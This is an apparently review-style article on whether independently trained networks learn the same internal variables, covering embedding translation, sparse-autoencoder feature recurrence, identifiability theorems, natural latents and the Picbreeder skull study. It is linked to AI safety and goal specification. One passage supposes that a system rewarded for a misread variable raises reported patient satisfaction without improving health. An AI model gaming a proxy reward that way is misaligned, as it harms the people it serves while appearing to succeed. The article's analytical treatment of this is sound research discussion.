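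### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Text-embedding models turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated one model's embeddings into another's without using any text embedded by both. Their method, vec2vec, learned from two separate sets of a million passages, one for each model.

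The method trains a translator with several losses. An adversarial loss rewards translations that a second network cannot distinguish from real embeddings in the target space. A cycle loss penalizes differences between a vector and the result of translating it to the target space and back. A third loss penalizes changes in the inner products between passage embeddings.

The last loss addresses a separate non-identifiability problem. Following a perfect translator with a map that leaves the target distribution unchanged produces wrong translations with the right distribution. If the map is invertible, the cycle loss does not penalize the error either. Preserving inner products rules out most such maps. When Jha and colleagues removed this loss for one pair of models, the share of passages whose translation was closest to the correct target fell from 91 percent to zero. However, accuracy also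 fell to zero without careful tuning, so part of the effect may come from unstable training.

With the full method, this share was 82 to 100 percent for models built on different underlying networks, with 8,192 candidates. The average cosine similarity between a translation and its target was 0.74 to 0.87, whereas before translation the two models' embeddings of the same passage were nearly perpendicular, with averages between −0.03 and 0.04. The models' embeddings therefore had similar geometry but unrelated coordinates.

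*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or exceeded these results with a linear map that stays close to a rotation. The method finds clusters in each space, pairs them by comparing the similarities between cluster centres, fits a rotation to the resulting approximate matches and refines it. This works only because the embeddings form an irregular cloud, since every rotation would fit a round Gaussian cloud equally well.

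These results are strong evidence of shared geometry, but the case was favourable because the models all embed text for similar purposes and Jha and colleagues chose the best of several training runs. Translators trained on Wikipedia passages were less reliable on medical records, where accuracy ranged from 1 to 60 percent when the two models had different underlying networks. For translations to or from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0 to 72 percent. A good translation also does not require either model to have a coordinate for any particular factor, since it maps whole vectors.

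### Whether individual features recur

Most of the evidence about individual features comes from the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. Researchers usually train two autoencoders on the same network, so that both sets of directions lie in the same space. This tests whether the method finds the same features twice, which it must do before researchers can use its features to compare different networks.

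Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features, and they differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which adds it to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

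By this standard, 42 percent of the features recurred. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in one run appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to short pieces of text inside longer words.

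Better matching does not seem to raise these figures much. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same result when they let several features share a partner, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that the two matching rules selected nearly identical sets. Training has a larger effect. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it. An older design that penalizes the sum of the activations also gave more stable features, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries of this kind reported more than 90 percent agreement.

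*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a higher average for GPT-2. Across 96 runs with 16,384 features each, a feature had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. Many features appeared in almost every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The 75 percent figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, because the model, layer and dictionary size differ and this paper's test uses only decoder directions.

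The same paper also describes a way to make dictionaries more stable by pooling features from several runs, keeping those that recurred most often and briefly training the new dictionary. This dictionary reconstructed the network's activity nearly as well as an ordinary one. But after further training, some features became less likely to recur, which suggests that unstable features help with reconstruction. Other researchers report more consistent features after tying them to examples in the data, arranging them in a fixed order or training on text that the model itself generated.

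Some methods can raise agreement between training runs without making the features more correct. The simplest is to use the same random seed every time. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had done this for every sparse autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect that the shared seed explains another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers.

There is less evidence about features in separately trained networks. Huh and colleagues cite the discovery of "Rosetta Neurons", individual neurons that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. By contrast, Oskin compared two language models and found that directions in their residual streams were about as far apart as random ones. These findings can both be true because activation functions act on neurons one at a time, so individual neurons can be special in a way that directions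 in the residual stream need not be.

### Two explanations for the agreement

One explanation is that training dynamics select among representations that achieve the same loss. Initialization, weight decay and the optimizer's noise lead different runs to similar representations. The deep linear network theorem is a precise example, in which the noise in SGD produces shared geometry. Huh and colleagues propose another version, in which larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple solutions.

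The other explanation is that the networks receive more information than the impossibility theorem assumes. Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers the case where only independent samples of x are observed. A classifier also trains on labels, a contrastive learner on which observations belong together, and a language model on which token follows each context. If only a few representations achieve the lowest loss given this information, training has few solutions to select among. Huh and colleagues similarly argue that the more tasks a representation must solve, the fewer representations will work.

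### What predictions reveal about the representation

Roeder and colleagues' theorem about identical predictions shows how labels can supply this information. In models that make the probability of label y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), like those Nielsen and colleagues studied, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and a reference label y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If a second network makes the same predictions,

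f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

for every label. With d dimensions and d linearly independent label differences, one can solve these equations for f(x), which gives f(x) = A f′(x) with the same matrix A for every input. If the second network's label differences also span its space, A is invertible. A language model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens has far more equations than it needs. The likelihood of x alone provides none of them.

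As Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, point out, this theorem relates two learned representations to each other and not to the ground-truth factors. To connect a classifier to those factors, they make four assumptions about how the data arise:

- There are finitely many classes, each with its own vector v_c of length 1. The vectors are numerous and spread out enough to cover all directions.
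- Every example belongs to exactly one class.
- The latent variables z of an example lie on a sphere and cluster evenly around the class vector, with density proportional to exp(α v_c·z). The constant α is the same for every class.
- A function that never maps two latent values to the same observation turns z into x.

Under these assumptions, a network that minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, recovers z up to a linear map. The argument is similar to Roeder and colleagues', with the true data-generating process in place of the second network. If the classes are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the true log-ratio between the probabilities of classes c and c′ is α(v_c − v_c′)·z. A perfectly trained classifier must match this log-ratio, so its representation must be a linear function of z.

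Human labels are not essential, since Reizinger and colleagues first proved a version in which each training image is its own class and the network has to recognize altered copies of it. In their experiments, networks trained on simple classification tasks from a standard disentanglement benchmark recovered the known factors up to a linear map, and stand-ins for such factors could be linearly decoded from networks trained on ImageNet photographs.

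However, class labels alone do not answer the two-worlds argument. If we give f(z) the same label as z, images and labels together will have the same distribution in both worlds. We can exclude world B by assuming that the latent variables of each class cluster evenly around one vector, which f(z) generally does not do. The labels make this assumption useful, but we can't use them to show that it is true of photographs.

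Huh and colleagues give a similar argument for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In their idealized world, the best representation satisfies

f(x)·f(x′) = log [P(x, x′) / (P(x)P(x′))] + constant

The logarithm measures how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. If each event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, these frequencies are the same for images and captions, so both networks learn the same inner products. Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions gave higher agreement. Even with a perfect one-to-one match, equal inner products determine the two sets of vectors only up to a rotation, so the networks would share the same geometry but could have different axes.

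### Pairs of observations in joint-embedding world models

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* studies a network that sees pairs of related observations, such as successive video frames. Training pulls the two representations in each pair together and forces the representations as a whole to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The paper assumes that the true latent variables are independent standard Gaussians and change from one observation to the next by

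z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. It proves that the loss is lowest exactly when the learned representation is a rotation or reflection of z.

The proof depends on nonlinear functions being harder to predict across a pair. If ρ = 0.9, the correlation between z₁ and its next value is 0.9, but for the quadratic feature (z₁² − 1)/√2 it is only 0.81. Cubic and higher features have lower correlations still, so any nonlinear part of the representation raises the loss. One such nonlinear map rotates each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This produces a spiral but leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged, so single observations can't rule it out. Pairs can, because the map separates points that were close together.

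An ordinary rotation turns both members of a pair equally and leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the pairs can't rule it out. The paper also proves that, within a broad class of worlds with independent latent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian latent variables guarantee linear recovery. Yet linear ICA can remove a leftover rotation only if at most one factor is Gaussian. So in the worlds where this theorem applies, networks share the true geometry, but nothing makes their axes match. Sharing the geometry is enough for some uses, and the paper proves that planning in the learned space gives the same actions if rotating the state does not change the costs.

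In simulations that satisfied the assumptions and had up to 1,024 latent variables, a linear map from the representation explained more than 99.9 percent of the variance in those variables. The paper describes identifiability as a joint property of the world and the learner.

### What remains for training to select

These theorems leave a linear map or a rotation undetermined. A linear map can stretch some directions more than others, which can change which inputs are neighbours. The information in the labels may therefore explain why one network's representation is a linear function of another's, but not why the same inputs are neighbours in both.

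Shi and colleagues' experiments with a linear autoencoder show that the training procedure can select a particular geometry when more data alone cannot. Any two perfect solutions are related by an invertible linear map. As in the earlier linear networks, runs of gradient flow from different starting weights end with different distances. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances or neighbours to within the chosen tolerance at any finite sample size. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when there were at least 4,096 samples. Using a small initialization or the same matrix for both encoder and decoder had the same effect.

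Nonlinear image classifiers followed this pattern less closely. Weight decay again helped runs agree on distances. But with 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without it, contrary to what Shi and colleagues had predicted before the experiment.

The choice of objective also affects the geometry. Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive losses in a small model whose optimum they could compute. With enough data, both losses put the distances between inputs in the same order. None of 96 pairs agreed on the complete order with about 270 million examples, but 94 did with 17 billion. One loss compressed long distances more than the other, so the distances themselves stayed different however much data the learners had.

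This difference between objectives does not explain the gap between real vision and language models. Allowing any increasing function of the distances, rather than only a linear one, explained only about 0.1 percent more of the mismatch. Most of the remaining mismatch comes from differences in which inputs the models place closer together.

The two explanations are compatible because labels, pairs and next tokens can determine a representation up to a linear map, and training can then select among the geometries that remain possible. How much each contributes in large networks is unknown, partly because these networks often have similar objectives, optimizers and training data at the same time.

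### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could test the explanations by changing the extra information while keeping the distribution of single images fixed. The test would use synthetic images whose independent factors z are known, and entangled factors f(z) constructed as in Theorem 1. It would need two data sets of image pairs. The second image in each pair would come from redrawing a single coordinate of z in one data set and of f(z) in the other. Because z and f(z) have the same distribution, individual images would have the same distribution in both data sets, and only the pairing would differ.

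The next step is to train the same network on each data set, with the same settings and many seeds, using an objective for finding coordinates that stay the same within a pair. The learned coordinates can then be compared with both z and f(z). If the information in the pairs determines the result, the network should recover z from the first data set and f(z) from the second. If the training procedure determines it, the axes should be the same for both data sets.

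The second half of the experiment would keep the pairs fixed and change the optimizer, weight decay and size of the starting weights. If the representations changed, that would show the influence of training. Researchers should measure both individual coordinates and neighbour overlap at several scales, since training might affect only the geometry. They would also need untrained networks for comparison, because images with similar pixels may be neighbours in any network.

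Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Träuble and colleagues used only pairs that differed in the true factors, which the architecture may also have favoured. Zietlow and colleagues' results for PCL and SlowVAE suggest that the information in sequences can determine the axes for one method, while the biases of another can override it.

A similar test for language models would compare a pair trained on the same text with different optimizers to a pair trained on unrelated text with the same optimizer. If the first pair were much more alike, that would suggest the similarity comes from the information in the text rather than the training dynamics. Results from the Pythia models that kept their neighbours across seeds can't separate these explanations, because those models shared both the text and the optimizer.

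## What the dispute means for the hope that networks share human concepts

Some AI safety researchers hope that neural networks will come to use human concepts without anyone building them in. In 2021 John Wentworth turned this hope into a research programme with *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis has three parts:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
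- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. If balls bounce around in a closed box, chaos soon wipes out all information about where each one started, leaving only their number, their total energy and the volume of the box.

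Wentworth is interested in this because of the problem of giving AI systems goals. People care about trees, cars and other people, not directly about the positions of particles. Anyone who wants to check or change what an AI system pursues therefore has to find the parts of it that correspond to the things people care about. Suppose z₁ is a patient's health, z₂ is the patient's reported satisfaction, and a network represents only the 45-degree mixtures u₁ and u₂ from the earlier example. An engineer who mistakes u₁ for health might reward the system for raising it. But the system can raise u₁ by 1 by raising reported satisfaction by 1.41, without improving the patient's health.

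Tools that put a network's activity into words don't remove this difficulty. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning a language model's internal activity into readable text. The output is in human words whatever the model represents, so the model's variables don't necessarily match those words just because the text is readable.

### An argument with three premises

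One can reconstruct the argument for shared concepts as follows:

1. Independently trained networks learn the same internal variables.
2. They do so because of the world they learn about, and not because of training methods and data that they have in common.
3. Human concepts are among the variables that the world favours in this way.

If all three are true, future networks should contain human concepts even if people train them by new methods.

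The evidence for the first premise is mixed, because networks agree more on broad categories than on individual features. Training dynamics can support the premise, since separate runs can agree if stochastic gradient descent or a VAE's diagonal encoder selects the same solution each time.

Non-identifiability threatens the second premise. By the two-worlds argument, the observations alone cannot select the factors. If the optimizer or the encoder selects them, the agreement between networks may not extend to brains, which don't learn using optimizers such as Adam. Defending the first premise by appealing to training therefore weakens the second. Agreement among a hundred networks with the same architecture, optimizer and training text is also closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

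This objection is weaker where brains and networks have the same biases. For example, an engineer can give a network the brain's constraints on energy use and firing rates, and some networks learn from sequences, as brains do. But a shared bias can still lead both to the wrong variables, as the energy constraint does for some distributions.

People write the text that language models learn from, and they choose what to photograph and how to label it. Networks trained on this data may share human concepts because they imitate people. Shared concepts would still help people understand today's language models, but they wouldn't show that a system trained on raw sensor data would learn the same concepts.

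On the third premise, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A few examples could not single out one meaning among all possible ones, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. This suggests that people divide up the world in similar ways. But people also have similar brains, bodies and surroundings, so their agreement is open to the same objection as agreement between networks.

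The word "natural" can also refer to two different claims. In the discussion below *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter separates a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one. Several sets of concepts might all be useful for the same phenomenon, as competing scientific schools seem to show. The commenter believes only in the useful version but remains optimistic because an AI system might learn enough useful abstractions to include ours, though someone would still have to identify which ones are ours.

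### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell later looked for conditions under which one learner's latent variables must be recoverable from another's. They divide the observations into parts, such as X₁ and X₂, and call a latent variable Λ natural if it satisfies two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

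The second is redundancy, which means that each part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Redundancy holds only approximately in practice, so the condition is that the uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing any single part Xᵢ, H(Λ | Xᵢ), is at most some small ε.

Suppose a bag contains two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches, X₁ and X₂, and Λ is the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because the batches are related only through the coin. Redundancy depends on the length of a batch:

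| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the coin after one batch (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.003 |

With ten flips per batch, the kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent.

The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. In the exact case, if Λ mediates and R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) is redundant, then X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Both equal R, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so R can take only one value once Λ is known. In the approximate case, the uncertainty about R given Λ is at most the sum of the errors in the conditions. For the batches of ten flips, that is about 0.005 bits.

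A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so each of two natural latents determines the other. They carry the same information.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the optimizer

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them differently. Each learner's latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can be sure that hers is a function of any latent variable Bob might use exactly when hers is natural. It has to be natural because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself, since either one mediates trivially, so Alice's must be computable from each of them alone.

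The theorem covers many ordinary VAEs. If the decoder adds independent noise to each pixel, the pixels are independent given the latent variables z, so z mediates between any two parts of the image. If the left and right halves of the images have a natural latent, then z determines that natural latent in every such VAE that fits the data perfectly, whatever the seed, optimizer or architecture. The same would be true of a brain that makes the same predictions and whose internal variables mediate between the halves.

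This is the best available support for the second premise, because the agreement follows from the distribution of the observations rather than from any tendency of the training process. But it only concerns information.

### Why the coordinates remain free

The conditions don't mention coordinates. If Λ is natural, so is any invertible function of it, because relabelling its values leaves both conditions true.

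Suppose each batch now contains ten flips of each of two coins, A and B, drawn separately from the bag. One description records the kind of A and the kind of B. Another records the kind of A and whether the two coins match. Each description consists of two independent yes-or-no facts, each with probability one half, and each description determines the other. They are equally natural over the two batches. But replacing A with a coin of the other kind changes one fact in the first description and both in the second.

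This is the rotation problem with yes-or-no variables. It also means that we can't use natural latents to choose between z and f(z) in the two-worlds argument. If z as a whole is natural over some parts of the image, then f(z) is too, because f is invertible.

Other groupings of the observations can separate the coordinates. If X₁ and X₂ contain only flips of coin A, then the kind of A is natural over them, while "the coins match" is not, because A's flips contain no information about B. Someone who knows which flips belong to which coin can therefore recover the kind of each coin separately. This extra knowledge makes the coordinates identifiable, as the labels and pairs do in earlier sections.

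### When no natural latent exists

Many ordinary distributions have no exact natural latent. One exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that common value.

The running example, x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, has no exact natural latent, even though a pair of factors, z₁ and z₂, generated it. Any value of x₁ can occur with any value of x₂, so a function of one can always equal a function of the other only if both functions are constant. A constant is redundant, but it does not mediate between the measurements, because they are correlated.

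Allowing a small error can make the conditions too easy to satisfy. The mutual information between x₁ and x₂ is only 0.16 bits, so a constant, which carries no information about the factors, satisfies both conditions to within 0.16 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. Whether most flips are heads is nearly redundant, with an error of 0.058 bits, because the batches disagree only when the bias is close to one half. But the majority does not mediate between the batches, because even if we know that both are mostly heads, 900 heads in the first still makes 900 in the second more likely. The bias mediates exactly, but no finite batch determines it exactly. By their theorem, the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

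*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a different redundancy condition, under which any one part must give about as much information about the latent variable as all the parts together. The coin's bias does not quite meet this condition either. Doubling the number of flips reduces the uncertainty about the bias by a factor of √2, so a second, equally long batch adds about half a bit, however long the batches are. Rounding the bias to a few values makes it more redundant but worse at mediating between the batches, which still share the information lost in rounding.

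Also, not every human concept is a natural latent over the obvious parts. For example, no single chair in a room of three contains the information that there are three. One could look for "three" in a collection of such rooms instead, but that means choosing the parts to suit the concept.

### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's programme in detail. One of their objections is that redundancy depends on how one divides the world into variables. Their example is two particles on a line whose positions are either both positive or both negative.

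Suppose the particles' positions, x₁ and x₂, both have mean 5 or both have mean −5, with equal probability, and each has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The sign of the mean is then an almost perfectly natural latent. It mediates exactly, because the positions are independent given the sign, and it can be inferred from either position alone with an error rate of about 3 in 10 million. A physicist might instead describe the particles by their centre of mass, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and their separation, x₁ − x₂. These two quantities are independent, and the separation contains no information about the sign. The sign is therefore no longer redundant, and the only natural latent over the new variables is a constant.

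Wentworth replied that physics determines the right way to divide the world into parts. Influences travel locally, so variables that mix distant patches of space are artificial, and an agent's senses will not normally measure them. It doesn't matter how one describes the contents of each patch. The critics doubted that locality settles the question, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable and many local changes of description can add up to a global one. Locality is still a more specific assumption than simplicity, and it can be tested in particular cases. It helps less with text or the activity inside a network, where the natural parts are not obvious.

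They also objected that the theory deals with information and ignores how a system encodes it. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original for anyone with the key, and in principle for anyone with unlimited computing power. A network could likewise encode a human concept in a form that nobody can decode. Wentworth agreed this gap was real and called it a main focus of current work. The theorems in *Natural Latents* don't close it, because they show that Λ is a function of Bob's latent variable but don't limit how hard that function is to compute.

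Some of the early theorems applied only in the limit of infinite distance. This limit excludes many useful concepts, such as the speed of a gear, which matters to someone a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection, and the 2025 theorems partly address it by including error terms for finite systems.

The critics were also troubled by the lack of experiments. In 2021, Wentworth planned to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate which information matters at a distance, and check whether that information matches human concepts and whether trained networks learn it. The aim was to build an "abstraction thermometer" that would find the natural concepts in any environment. Almost two years later, there had been no major test. Wentworth answered that the priority was to find the right theory quickly, and that experiments were worth running when they helped.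 This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it leaves the claim about human concepts supported mostly by examples and intuition.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that training leads to human-like organization, even when a network's outputs are perfect. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by viewing 15 at a time and choosing the parents of the next generation. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks and gradually enlarged them.

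Kumar and colleagues took the network that produced one of the images, a skull, and rewrote it in ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same picture by gradient descent. The two networks' images look identical. Each hidden neuron has a value for every pixel, so one can display its activity as a picture too.

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures formed by hidden neurons are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights of the evolved network, some changes widened the mouth or closed an eye. Varying the trained network's weights distorted the skull without clear meaning.

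The trained network's organization has been called a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job, such as drawing the left and right sides of an image, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs unrelated things. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes as rare among the representations that solve a given problem.

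To draw a symmetric face, a network can compute |x|, the distance from the vertical axis, and use one mechanism for both sides. A fractured network instead uses one mechanism when x is positive and a separate copy when x is negative. Both networks produce the same output for every pixel, but altering a weight in the shared mechanism changes both eyes, while altering a weight in one of the copies changes only one eye. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but different under intervention.

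This goes beyond the rotation problem, because a network with two copies differs from a network with one by more than a mixing of coordinates. It is also compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. A network with separate mechanisms for counting pencils and counting chickens may contain all the information about number without having a single part that represents number.

Kumar and colleagues compare the evolved network to a human brain and the trained one to a language model that learns to reproduce human output. If the comparison holds, imitation alone would not give networks human concepts in a usable form. They report that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gave the right answer for every kind of object. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have learned one general procedure,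 or may have enough separate procedures to cover the common cases.

### How far the skull result generalizes

A simple rotation of coordinates is unlikely to explain why the trained network looks disorganized. Kumar and colleagues looked for tidy features in a different coordinate system with principal component analysis, and also varied the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The trained network still looked disorganized, while the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways. These results don't rule out every possible recoding.

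A bigger problem is that the network was trained on one picture of a skull, in which the mouth never varied separately from the eyes. A single skull provides no distribution over skulls, so training had no natural latent to find. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that training on many skulls might make the network switch to a unified representation. They also allow that other architectures or carefully chosen regularization might help, but they worry that rare subjects at the edge of human knowledge will always have too few examples.

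The evolved network also had an advantage in the comparison. People had guided its ancestors for generations, and symmetry appeared in that lineage long before the skull did. Human choices may therefore be why its weights have meanings people recognize. Gradient descent is probably not the only cause of the disorder. An earlier experiment evolved networks directly towards Picbreeder images, without people choosing along the way, and the resulting networks were larger and more complicated than the originals.

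Later experiments indicate that the outcome depends heavily on the training procedure. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained its other weights, which produced partly symmetric hidden features. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, in one case reducing 5,477 weights to 343. To score a network, they changed one weight at a time, used a vision–language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object, and calculated the share of weights that passed. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0, while theirs, with the same number of weights, scored above 0. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular network depth.

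Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. They trained a second, small network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and penalized the first network when this failed:

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

Rescaling the activity before measuring the error prevented the first network from lowering the penalty just by shrinking its activity. A network trained with the penalty to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular hidden features. The penalty also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. When weight decay was used both with and without the penalty, the median run with the penalty generalized in about one-twelfth as many steps.

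These studies make it less likely that gradient descent always leads to fractured solutions. They also weaken the claim that the world determines how a network organizes information, because the pictures stayed the same while the wiring, depth or loss changed. Even a regular representation need not match human concepts. The grokking result shows that the penalty speeds up generalization on one arithmetic task, but it doesn't show that the network's features match a human concept of division.

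### Comparisons with brains and human judgments

The third premise needs evidence about people as well as networks. Researchers commonly show the same images to a network and to a person or animal, fit a linear map from the network's activity to recorded brain activity, and test the map on new images. Huh and colleagues cite alignment with brains as part of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

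However, a network can predict neural responses well without sharing the brain's coordinates. If a neuron responds to z₁ and a network represents only u₁ and u₂, regression will find z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and predict the neuron perfectly. Comparing networks with people's judgments of image similarity has the same limitation when the comparison relies on distances, because a rotation leaves distances unchanged.

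A network can predict brain activity using different information from what the brain uses. Suppose a brain region responds to an object's shape while a network represents only its texture, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 in ordinary photographs. The network will explain 64 percent of the variance in the region's response, even on new photographs. If experimenters vary shape and texture independently, the network will explain none of the variance.

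Bowers and colleagues argue, in a reply to commentators on their work on models of human vision, that the field makes many unjustified claims about correspondences between networks and people. They attribute this partly to how researchers evaluate the correspondences and partly to "marketing hype". They still expect deep networks to play an important role in the study of human vision. The disagreement is over what counts as evidence. Separating shape from texture would be a stronger test than predicting responses to more photographs, because the two are correlated in photographs and a network can succeed by using the wrong one. To test whether learning about the world tends to produce human concepts, researchers would also have to compare people with networks that differ in their optimizers, architectures and sources of data, including data that people did not write, label or select.
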